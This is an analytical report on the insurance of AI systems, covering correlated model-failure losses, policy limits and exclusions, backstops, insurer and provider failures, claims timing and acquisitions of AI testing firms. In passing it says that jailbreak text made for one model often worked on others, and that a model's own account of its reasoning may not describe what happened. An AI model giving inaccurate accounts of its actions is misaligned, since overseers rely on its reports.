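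Insurers have already faced one large failure of ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Insurers could afford that partly because the cyber market collects close to $15 billion a year in premiums, and partly because many policies only began paying after an outage had lasted several hours. A faulty AI agent might be harder to notice than a crashed computer, and could keep making bad decisions for weeks.

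Cyber insurers have had to plan for years for failures shared by many companies, though AI may make such failures larger or more common. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that insuring AI differs from cyber insurance because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But the CrowdStrike failure, which he uses earlier to show how AI losses might spread, is a counterexample, since one supplier's mistake reached thousands of companies at once.

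### How limits leave customers short

The start-up whose customer-service agent cost a bank $600,000 has a policy with a $1 million limit per claim, a $1.5 million aggregate limit and a $100,000 retention. If the faulty model update caused the same loss at 20 banks, and the start-up owed each of them the full amount, it would owe $12 million in total.

The insurer pays $500,000 of each claim, as before, so three banks' claims use up the aggregate limit. The other 17 banks have to collect $10.2 million from the start-up, which probably doesn't have it. Banks that settle early could recover everything, while equally deserving banks that take longer could get very little.

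The insurer might pay even less, because many liability policies treat claims with a common cause as a single claim. Under such a policy, the start-up would pay one retention and the insurer would pay $1 million in total for all 20 banks. When one failure affects many customers, the wording of this clause matters more than a modest difference in the advertised limit.

Insurers can also protect themselves across the whole portfolio. These are some ways they could treat the 40 claims of $2 million each:

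| Terms for a shared model failure | Insurer pays | Customers are left with |
|---|---|---|
| Full limits apply | $80 million | $0 |
| Each policy pays at most $500,000 for such a failure | $20 million | $60 million |
| All customers share a $30 million aggregate limit | $30 million | $50 million |
| The policies exclude failures of the supplier's model | $0 | $80 million |

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that they cannot currently insure because too many could happen together, such as those from failures of upstream model suppliers. AIUC led the report, and the co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and of the broker Aon. Not every author endorses every claim, and the advice doesn't show whether AIUC's own policies contain this exclusion. A start-up should still ask about it, because a faulty update from its model supplier may be the loss it can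 do least to prevent.

Such an exclusion would be difficult to apply. Suppose the update made the model slightly more willing to grant refunds, and the start-up had set no daily limit. The insurer could blame the model supplier, while the start-up could blame its own missing limit to keep its cover. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers can't enforce these exclusions without adequate logs of what the agent did. Those logs make an agent easier to insure, but they could also help the insurer refuse a claim.

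A less drastic option is a sublimit, which is a smaller limit for AI losses. AgentInsured reports that Beazley and QBE cap AI-related payments in some cyber policies at about 10% of the total limit, so a $10 million policy would pay at most about $1 million for such losses. Another AgentInsured page describes a Chubb exclusion for AI incidents that could affect many customers at once, with isolated incidents still covered. The site gets some facts wrong, including AIUC's name, so buyers should check these terms with the insurers.

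### Spreading the risk across models

Property insurers limit how many houses they cover on one stretch of coast. An AI insurer could similarly limit how many of its customers use one model. Suppose a model's failure leads to claims from 30% of the customers who use it. If half of the 400 companies use the model, the insurer faces 60 claims, or $120 million. If only a fifth use it, the insurer faces 24 claims, or $48 million.

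To do this, the insurer has to know which models its customers use. A 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, quoted by Allen, found that insurers collected little information on AI use and often could not tell whether a customer used AI at all. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed not only counting the institutions that share a model but also recording the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, and how long people would need to detect and reverse its mistakes. These measures would help an insurer estimate how much a shared failure could cost before anyone stopped it.

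Market concentration also makes it hard for insurers to spread their risk. Three suppliers are behind most deployments, so an insurer that wanted no more than a fifth of its customers on any one supplier's models would have to turn away many companies. Small AI insurance programmes that are trying to grow have little reason to do that.

Diversification may also reduce insurers' risk less than calculated. In research reported in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026), the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even between customers with different providers. This could happen because different models run on the same cloud service or learn the same mistake from similar training data. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere found that text designed to make one model break its rules often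 worked on others. A court ruling that made companies liable for a common use of AI could also lead to claims against users of every model.

The industry broadly agrees that dependence on a few models is a serious problem. Leung and colleagues call it the only obstacle to insuring AI that insurers haven't dealt with in some form before. According to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says the resulting losses are harder to model than natural disasters, which have clearer boundaries in place and time. In a joint report quoted by Asia Insurance Review, Armilla and the broker Lockton Re question whether ordinary portfolio management methods will work for AI at all, even though Armilla has a commercial interest in AI being insurable.

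There is less agreement about whether the risk of one failure affecting many policyholders at once will stop the market from growing. Allen notes that the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They wrote that existing policies were already paying some AI claims, and they expected a specialist market to develop as it had for cyber risk. That forecast is reasonable for ordinary mistakes by AI systems, but a market can grow for many years before a shared failure tests whether its insurers can pay.

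### What the largest AI developers can buy

The companies that supply the models have trouble insuring themselves. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from Aon. Another person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower, according to a copy of the article, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from the lawsuits OpenAI faced.

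Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, told the newspaper that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that supply AI models. He was most worried that a supplier's mistake could cause losses at many companies, which he called "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover and 30 times AIUC's advertised limit. It would use up more than a century of premiums from the 400-policy portfolio. When a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in 2025, Semafor reported that Anthropic would pay part of it from its own funds. Anthropic later confirmed in its IPO prospectus that insurance had not covered the whole settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus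 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover.

However, the settlement is a poor guide to what faulty AI products might cost. Authors sued over how Anthropic had obtained their books, not over anything its models had done for a customer. The settlement was also a single company's loss, whereas Kalinich is concerned about thousands of losses that are each affordable but happen at once.

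A shortage of cover for developers affects everyone further down the supply chain. An insurer that pays a start-up's claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. Allen quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit the company's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and says other large suppliers have similar terms. If each of the 40 companies had paid its supplier $200,000 in that period, the insurer could recover at most $8 million of its $80 million. Some suppliers promise broader protection against copyright claims, but that would not cover wrongly granted refunds.

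OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive can make it easier to set money aside and buy reinsurance, but it adds no new money for claims unless an outside reinsurer takes some of the risk. If OpenAI put $500 million into a captive with no reinsurance and the captive paid a $500 million claim, OpenAI would lose $500 million.

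### Pools and government backstops

Trout and colleagues think companies could buy cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data, agree on standards and model disasters together. They also estimate that private insurers and reinsurers could bear a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. The cover reported for OpenAI is smaller, partly because the whole industry can bear more than it will risk on one customer, and partly because insurers currently have little trust in their own estimates.

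For larger disasters, their report considers several sources of money. AI developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but let the insurer keep the investors' money if a defined disaster happens. Governments would bear most of the cost beyond what these sources cover.

American nuclear insurance combines private cover with a second layer shared by reactor owners. Since 2024 the private cover has been $500 million per site, and the owners' layer provides up to about $166 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total. Allen favours a similar arrangement for AI and cites the AIUC-led report's figures of about $500 million in private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The federal government would backstop both.

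The industry pool would be harder to build for AI. The owners of nearly 100 reactors share the cost in the United States, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If five of them shared a $20 billion layer equally, each would owe $4 billion, about 24 times the contribution for a reactor. Each may have that much in a good year. But a disaster caused by one company's model could frighten investors away from the others just when they had to pay into the pool. Collecting part of the money in advance would reduce this risk.

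Allen also expects difficulty in deciding when the backstop applies. Reactors are at known sites and supervised by a single agency, whereas a faulty model could cause losses in thousands of businesses with different regulators. He wants the law to define in advance what kind of failure counts, how large the combined loss must be and who certifies it. Merck's experience shows why these terms should be defined in advance. The drug company and its insurers argued for years over roughly $1.4 billion of insurance after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, because the insurers said that an exclusion for acts of war applied. They settled in January 2024.

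After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which delayed construction projects and threatened to ground airlines. In 2002, Congress promised to share insurers' losses from certified terrorist attacks. Britain had created a terrorism insurance pool in 1993, after IRA bombings in London. These schemes are encouraging because insurers returned to the market once their worst losses were capped.

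Allen argues that an AI backstop would cost nothing if it were never used, but this counts only direct payments. An insurer that knows the government will pay for the largest shared failures has less reason to limit how many of its customers use the same model. Allen reports that the AIUC-led authors cite evidence of moral hazard in the American terrorism scheme, which they say works in practice as a subsidy. Charging insurers for the guarantee, or making them keep a share of every loss, would help reduce this problem. Both require an estimate of the risk, and Allen accepts that the government should collect data on AI incidents before deciding how much to promise.

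Allen also proposes licensing independent bodies to verify AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored his paper. AIUC would gain customers from many of the measures its report recommends. Neither interest makes the proposals wrong, but legislators should want people who do not sell insurance or verification to estimate the possible losses.

### The bond insurers, 2007 to 2010

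Bond insurers were in some ways an extreme version of the AI programmes. Ambac and MBIA first guaranteed the debts of American cities, which rarely defaulted, then moved into mortgage securities and lost their top ratings as a result. By 2007 the industry had guaranteed more than $2 trillion of debt, about $100 for each dollar of its own capital, so it could survive only if losses stayed far below 1% of what it guaranteed.

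The insurers had spread their guarantees across many securities and parts of the country, but most of the mortgage guarantees depended on house prices not falling everywhere at once. When prices fell nationwide, the guarantees failed together. In December 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut the rating of ACA, a smaller bond insurer, from A to CCC in one step. Two others, Syncora and FGIC, stopped paying claims in 2009 on regulators' orders. In March 2010 the Wisconsin regulator took control of Ambac's worst guarantees and suspended payments on them. When payments resumed in 2012, policyholders initially received 25 cents on the dollar.

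Downgrades of bond insurers also hurt customers who had nothing to do with mortgages. A city that had paid for a top-rated guarantee now had a guarantee from a weakened company, even though the city was still paying its debts. Some bond insurers did much better. Assured Guaranty had taken on less of the worst mortgage risk and was strong enough to buy a rival, FSA, in 2009.

AI insurance is similar in that many seemingly separate promises can depend on one assumption, such as that a widely used model will keep working. If the insurers also rely on the same tests, they may all misjudge that assumption in the same way.

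AI liability insurers differ from bond insurers in how much they could owe. Bond insurers typically guaranteed every payment on a bond for decades and could not cancel if the risk grew. AI liability policies usually last a year and have fixed limits. Even if all 400 companies in the example used their full $2 million limits, the insurer would owe $800 million. If it had $80 million in capital behind the portfolio, that would be ten times its capital, while bond insurers promised about 100 times theirs.

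Bond insurers also sold little except financial guarantees, while companies such as Chaucer, QBE and Munich Re earn premiums from many kinds of insurance. A shared AI failure would therefore be much less likely to bankrupt them. The limits that protect them also make customers more likely to run out of cover while their insurer remains solvent. The comparison with bond insurers fits the proposed mutual for AI developers better, because it would insure one kind of risk for a few very similar customers.

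### Vesttoo, 2023

Vesttoo was an Israeli start-up that arranged reinsurance using money from investors. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2022. Many of the insurers it served were American, and some were fronting insurers, which for a fee issue policies for managing general agents (MGAs) and pass most of the risk to reinsurers.

American regulators generally let an insurer count reinsurance from a company outside their system only if that company provides collateral. Vesttoo's deals used letters of credit as collateral, in which a bank promises to pay on demand. In July 2023 it emerged that letters worth billions of dollars, many in the name of China Construction Bank, were fraudulent. Vesttoo filed for bankruptcy the next month.

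The insurers still owed their customers the full claims. Clear Blue, a fronting insurer, had to replace reinsurance while a rating agency reviewed its financial strength. Texas regulators temporarily supervised Homeowners of America, a home insurer that had also relied on a Vesttoo deal.

Suppose a fronting insurer issued the 400 AI policies and passed 90% of the risk to a reinsurer. After the shared failure, the insurer would expect to pay $8 million itself and collect the other $72 million from the reinsurer. If the reinsurer's collateral proved worthless, the insurer would have to pay all $80 million. With only $60 million of capital, it would fail, even if everyone had tested the AI systems properly and priced the policies correctly.

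Vesttoo's problem was fraud, which better estimates of the insured risks would not have prevented. The fraud came to light without a disaster, whereas a mistaken estimate of an AI model's reliability may stay hidden until the model fails. There is no public sign that the AI programmes rely on similar collateral. Munich Re backs aiSure with its own capital, and the named insurers behind Armilla and Testudo are established companies.

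The comparison is more useful for customers of a programme that doesn't name its insurer, as AIUC did not at its launch. Once the quote names the insurer, a broker can ask how much of each claim it keeps, who reinsures the rest, and whether a bank has directly confirmed any collateral. Insurers may refuse to disclose the reinsurance details, but it is reasonable to ask what share they keep. An insurer that keeps 50% of every claim has much more reason to check the agent's work than one that keeps 5%.

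## What happens when the provider, its insurer or the AI system changes

Even a well-funded insurer owes nothing if the policy has lapsed by the time the claim arrives. This matters in AI assurance because most specialist providers are only a few years old, and a bank may keep using an agent after the firm that tested it has closed. Any protection the bank or its supplier still has then depends on who made each promise.

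### If the assurance provider fails

Suppose the start-up that sold the bank its customer-service agent has a liability policy, a performance warranty and a certificate through one assurance provider, and that provider goes bankrupt in June 2027.

The liability policy is the safest of these because it is a contract between the start-up and an insurer. The insurer has to appoint someone else to handle claims and may need months to recover the provider's files. The start-up should keep its own copies of the policy, the application and the test report, since a later dispute could depend on what it told the insurer. It should also check that premium paid to a managing general agent (MGA) counts as paid to the insurer, in case the MGA fails before passing it on.

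If Armilla goes out of business, the buyer's protection depends on who signed the warranty. In the arrangement Armilla now sells, the vendor gives the warranty and an insurance policy reimburses the vendor, so neither contract depends on Armilla staying in business. Under Armilla's 2024 sample terms, which named no insurer, a buyer might have had to claim alongside Armilla's other creditors if it became insolvent.

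The start-up vendor may well fail before the assurance provider does. The bank would then have a claim in the vendor's bankruptcy, perhaps worth a few cents on the dollar, and an insurer that reimburses the vendor for its payments may owe nothing if the vendor pays nothing. Many American states let customers with extended warranties on goods such as cars and appliances claim from the insurer if the seller hasn't paid within 60 days, but those laws may not apply to a promise about an AI system's accuracy. Armilla doesn't explain in its public description of its warranties whether a vendor's customer can claim from the insurers behind them.

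Liability insurance is better in this respect. American policies normally state that the insured's bankruptcy does not release the insurer, and a 2010 British law lets claimants sue an insolvent company's insurer directly.

AIUC's certificate would lose its value fastest if the provider closed, because only AIUC runs the quarterly tests that the certificate requires. Certified companies would miss their next test within three months unless another body took over. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can move to another accredited certifier, and international rules normally give it six months to do so if the first one stops trading. The start-up's last test report would still be accurate, but only for the version that the provider tested.

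### A claim that arrives 18 months later

Liability insurance for professional and technology work is usually "claims-made", meaning that it pays only for claims made against the insured during the policy period. Often the insured must also report the claims within that period. Most claims-made policies exclude mistakes made before a specified "retroactive date". General liability policies more often cover injury or damage that happened during the policy period, even if the claim comes years later.

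An extended reporting period gives the insured more time to report claims after the policy ends, but only for mistakes made before it ended. Many policies include 30 or 60 days automatically and offer a year or more for an extra premium.

Suppose the start-up's policy is claims-made and runs from 1 January to 31 December 2027, with a retroactive date of 1 January 2027. The agent grants the $600,000 of wrong refunds in March 2027. This time the bank's auditors don't find them until September 2028, and the bank claims against the start-up that month. After a $100,000 retention, the start-up hopes to collect $500,000 from an insurer.

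| What the start-up did | What an insurer pays |
|---|---|
| Let the policy end and bought nothing | Nothing. An automatic 60 days would have run out on 29 February 2028 |
| Bought a 12-month extended reporting period | $500,000 under the 2027 policy |
| Bought a 2028 policy with a retroactive date of 1 January 2028 | Nothing, because the mistake came too early |
| Bought a 2028 policy that kept the 2027 retroactive date | $500,000 under the 2028 policy, if the start-up did not know about the refunds when it applied |
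| Found the refunds itself and reported them to the insurer in November 2027 | $500,000 under the 2027 policy, if its terms allow notice before a claim |

The start-up whose new policy had a later retroactive date is in the most frustrating position, because it was insured every day of both years and could have shown the bank a valid certificate throughout. This can easily happen when a provider fails and the customer has to find a new insurer in a hurry.

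A twelve-month extended reporting period might cost about as much as a year's cover, or $50,000 here, and a start-up that is closing down may not have the money. The extension also normally does not raise the policy's limits, so other claims from 2027 may already have used up the $1.5 million aggregate. The bank can require the start-up to keep its cover for two years after their contract ends, but a bankrupt start-up cannot do so. The bank's cheapest protection is to check the refunds every month, so that any claim reaches the insurer while the original policy is still running.

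If the insurer stops selling AI policies, the programme goes into run-off, meaning the insurer takes no new customers but still handles claims on old policies. It owes as much as before but has less commercial reason to settle quickly, because these customers will not be renewing. It may also hand the claims to a company that specialises in old policies and knows little about AI.

### If the insurer withdraws

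An MGA can issue policies only while an insurer authorises it to. The contract commonly lasts a year, after which the insurer can renew it, change its terms or let it end. Either side can usually end it earlier by giving notice, often about 90 days. The insurer can normally act at once if the MGA becomes insolvent, loses its licence or breaks the underwriting rules.

Policies that the MGA has already issued normally continue until they expire. If its authority ends on 31 December 2027, a start-up whose policy began on 1 November is covered for another ten months, but one whose policy expires on 15 January has two weeks to find a replacement. Some policies let the insurer cancel early, typically with 30 or 60 days' notice, so that clause is worth reading.

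Insurance Age's *Aspen Risk Management to be placed in runoff* reports that the insurer Aspen ended its agency agreement with its own British managing general agent (MGA) and expected the MGA to go into run-off as a result. Aspen said it was working with the MGA's management on its obligations to policyholders. The announcement was bad news for the MGA's staff and for customers hoping to renew, but it did not cancel Aspen's existing promises.

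Customers may not hear promptly when an insurer ends its contract with a managing general agent. The Kansas Insurance Department requires insurers to notify the state's insurance commissioner within 30 days of ending such a contract, but a start-up might learn of the change only when its broker tries to renew the policy.

An MGA with only one insurer would have to stop selling if that insurer left, so having several helps. Lion Specialty's *69% of MGA capacity sits with 10 carriers*, a broker's newsletter, observes that the MGAs that have kept their value tend to get no more than 40% of their capacity from any one insurer. If an insurer providing 40% of Testudo's $9.25 million limit left, Testudo could still offer $5.55 million while it looked for a replacement.

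But several insurers may leave together, because the others on a panel often follow the lead insurer's judgment and a serious AI failure would make all of them reconsider at once. The concentration mentioned in the newsletter's title also means that an MGA looking for a new insurer may have few to choose from. Armilla has some protection because Chaucer, which leads its agreement with insurers, is also a shareholder and would damage its own investment by leaving.

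An insurer's plans can also change with its owner. In October 2025 the investment firm Onex and the insurer AIG agreed to buy Convex, which backs Armilla's liability policies. A sale doesn't alter policies already in force, but new owners often review which lines of business to keep.

### Who bought the testing firms

In late 2025, Why You Should Join named Haize Labs, Robust Intelligence and CalypsoAI as independent firms competing with part of AIUC's business. Cisco already owned Robust Intelligence, F5 bought CalypsoAI that September, and Haize Labs found a buyer a year later.

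| Testing firm | Buyer and date announced | What became of its testing |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco, a network equipment maker, August 2024 | Part of Cisco AI Defense, a security product |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks, a security company, April 2025 | Part of Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform |
| CalypsoAI | F5, which sells application security, September 2025 | Sold as F5 AI Red Team, alongside F5 AI Guardrails |
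| Lakera | Check Point, a security company, September 2025 | Part of Check Point's AI security platform |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, March 2026 | Going into OpenAI's platform for AI agents, with a free open-source version continuing |
| Haize Labs | Beacon, which buys small software companies, September 2026 | Its staff became Beacon's research group |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike, a security company, November 2026 | Due to join CrowdStrike's Falcon platform |

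The prices help explain why the founders and investors sold. SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) notes that F5 paid more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised from investors. SecurityWeek gave Lakera's reported price as about $300 million. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites reported prices of $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler, which monitors AI agents after deployment. Anaconda, which supplies software for data scientists, also bought the AI security firm Enkrypt AI in August 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

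Most of these firms sold software that developers used to test their own systems, so their customers often weren't relying on them for an independent opinion. The security companies that bought them still sell the tools to outsiders and can afford to maintain them. F5 had revenue of $780 million in a single quarter, more than four times what it paid for CalypsoAI. CrowdStrike will pay part of the price for Dreadnode and Fiddler in shares that it hands over gradually, which gives their staff a reason to stay.

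The security companies also have an unusual conflict of interest. F5 (2025) introduced its testing product together with one that blocks harmful inputs and outputs, so finding faults in a customer's agent helps it sell the blocking product. It has less reason to be strict when the customer tests the agent again with that product in place. Check Point (2025) likewise bought Lakera to offer a complete range of AI security. A bank should therefore ask who ran the second test as well as the first.

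Promptfoo's sale raises a more direct conflict of interest, because its software tests applications built on models from OpenAI and its competitors. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep serving customers and supporting many companies' models. OpenAI (2026) also committed to developing the open-source version. That version is a safeguard because anyone can read the tests and check whether they favour OpenAI. Companies can also run it on their own computers, which matters to a start-up that uses a competitor's model and doesn't want OpenAI to see where its agent fails. If OpenAI stopped developing it, outsiders could maintain their own copy, but they would have to replace the work of a 23-person team to keep up with new attacks.

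Outside clients of Haize Labs seem to have lost the most from its sale to Beacon. *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Air Canada and Deloitte among the companies Haize Labs had helped. *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Haize Labs' chief executive will lead the AI system that Beacon installs across the 45 software companies it owns. Those companies gain an expert tester, but a bank buying software from one of them would rely on tests by the seller's own group.

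The effect of selling an assurance provider depends mainly on the buyer's other business. If an AI developer bought Armilla, customers would have good reason to doubt Armilla's tests of that developer's models. If Chaucer bought all of Armilla, the tester would belong to a company that pays when the tests are wrong, which might make the testing stricter. Hartford Steam Boiler has been sold to insurers twice and still inspects boilers.

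A testing product can close even when its owner is rich. In June 2026, OpenAI told users in *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (2026) that it was winding down its older testing service. The guide explains how to rebuild each test by hand. It warns that some scores may differ between the two systems and advises users to check any automated grader before relying on it.

A change of grader could affect a warranty. Suppose a vendor guarantees 92% accuracy and its software is right 92.5% of the time. If a new grader wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers, the score falls to about 90.7% and the vendor appears to have broken its promise, although the software hasn't changed. A warranty should therefore specify the test data, the grader and its version, and require a comparison of the old and new graders before any switch.

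### When the AI system changes

Software updates make test evidence outdated much faster than the sale of a company does. AIUC's filing to the Financial Stability Board lists changes that should prompt a bank to reconsider an earlier assessment. They include a new model version, new instructions to the agent, access to another payment system, a higher transaction limit and a different group of customers. Some of the changes happen outside the system, such as the discovery of a new kind of attack, so an agent can become less safe even if nobody has modified it since its test.

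AIUC generally recommends repeating only the tests that a change could affect, provided the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. This is sensible for a change like a new refund limit, which has little to do with whether the agent leaks addresses, but a new underlying model could alter almost anything the agent does. The recommendation also works against AIUC's interest in selling repeat tests.

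A fixed testing schedule can leave a long gap. The bank's agent lost $600,000 in a month, or about $20,000 a day. If an update causes that fault on a random day and nobody notices before the next test, the average loss is:

| Outside tests | Average wait for the next test | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 45 days | $900,000 |
| Every month | 15 days | $300,000 |
| Before each update goes live | None | $0, if the test finds the fault |

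Testing before each update is the best of these, but a small test can miss a real decline in performance. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly granted 10 refunds in 2,000 test conversations. If the new version grants 20, its measured failure rate rises from 0.5% to 1%. The usual margin of error for the difference between two such tests is about 0.53 percentage points, so that increase could be due to chance. With 8,000 conversations in each test, the margin falls to about 0.27 points, and the same increase in the failure rate would exceed it.

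An update can also cancel a warranty. Armilla's 2024 sample warranty, for example, has an exclusion for changes made by the vendor. If the vendor in the earlier customs-form example replaced its model in May and accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, the freight company could lose its $400,000 refund even though it had no part in the decision to replace the model.

Selarnick and Hoffnagle advise companies to state whether a warranty includes updates and whether retraining the AI resets the cover. A reset protects the freight company well if the vendor must pass the original 92% test again. But if the target becomes whatever the new version scores, the vendor can lower its promise by retraining the model.

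The insurer can fairly object to covering every update, because it priced the coverage for the model it tested and the vendor could switch to a cheaper one the next day. But a warranty that ends with any change gives the vendor a reason to postpone security fixes. A reasonable compromise is for the vendor to test each major update before release. If the update passes, the warranty continues, and if it fails, the vendor keeps the old version available. Urgent security fixes could go live first and be tested within a week or so.

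Change-notice clauses help only if the notice arrives early enough. The start-up may promise to warn the bank 30 days before changing the underlying model, but it rents that model from a larger company. It can often use a fixed version until the supplier retires it. If the supplier gives only 14 days' notice of a change, the start-up cannot give the bank 30. A small customer has little power to negotiate longer notice, and AIUC asks in its filing that authorities and the industry work towards consistent change notices from suppliers.

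The start-up's insurance policy may also require it to report major changes or keep to a testing schedule, and missing one test could put a claim at risk. But under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer generally cannot use a breach of a safety condition to refuse a claim if the customer shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. For example, a claim over refunds should survive a missed test for offensive language, but it might fail if the start-up had missed a test of the refund tool.

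Good records can show whether an update caused a loss. AIUC recommends recording what the agent received, which tools it used, what permissions it had and who approved its actions. It advises against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not describe what happened. For the bank, it would be most useful to also record which version of the agent handled each refund, because whether the warranty pays could depend on when the mistakes began.

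### Whether the provider will last

Insurance commissions alone will not support a specialist provider for some time. Suppose it has 30 employees who cost an average of $200,000 a year each, or $6 million in total. A 15% commission on a $50,000 premium is $7,500, so it would need 800 customers to cover those salaries. If it also sells certification and testing, and earns a total of $70,000 from each customer as in the AIUC example, it would need 86.

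This is a practical argument for selling tests and insurance together, regardless of how that affects the quality of the tests. Certificates that need renewing every year also bring in steadier income than single assessments. Until a provider has enough customers, it depends on investors, much as METR depends on donors. A provider with $15 million in cash, annual costs of $6 million and annual income of $2 million could last almost four years. With no income, it could last two and a half years.

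Why You Should Join describes AIUC's team as building "for durability, not exit velocity", meaning it doesn't intend to sell quickly. That may be sincere, but venture investors usually want their money back within about ten years, through a sale or a stock market listing. The prices paid for other testing firms will make offers tempting, and a provider that runs short of money may have no better option than to sell.

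Relying on a few large customers can be a problem even for a growing provider. If one customer supplies 30% of its income, refusing that customer a certificate could mean dismissing staff. Relying on one insurer is riskier still, because losing it would stop insurance sales to everyone. According to Lion Specialty's newsletter, the stronger MGAs have loss ratios that have held up through a full cycle of rising and falling prices. The AI liability programmes are too new to have shown this.

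A bank can reduce its exposure to all this through its contract with the start-up. It should ask for these terms:

- The start-up keeps its liability cover, with the same retroactive date, for at least two years after the contract ends, and tells the bank promptly if the cover lapses.
- If the start-up cannot pay under its warranty, the bank can claim directly from the insurer.
- The start-up gives notice of changes to the model, the agent's instructions, its tools or its spending limits, and repeats the relevant tests before they go live.
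- The warranty states which updates it covers, how the parties will measure performance after an update, and what happens if the testing tool is no longer available.
- The bank receives the full test reports and can keep them if the assurance provider closes.
- The bank can leave without a penalty if the start-up loses its insurance, or if a competitor of the start-up's model supplier buys the firm that tests the agent.

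The bank can also ask for information from the assurance provider, through the start-up or its broker:

- the name of the insurer on the policy, its share of the risk, and the date when the MGA's authority comes up for renewal
- who would handle claims and keep the records if the MGA closed
- how many months the provider could operate without new investment
- the share of its income that comes from its largest customer, and the share of its capacity that comes from its largest insurer
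- the exact version of the agent that it tested, the date of the test, and any faults that remain open

Private companies often refuse to disclose their finances, and a small buyer may get only a few of these terms. The insurer's name, the retroactive date and the tested version should be easy to get, because the start-up needs all three for its own insurance. If the start-up can't supply them, it probably hasn't checked what its insurance covers.
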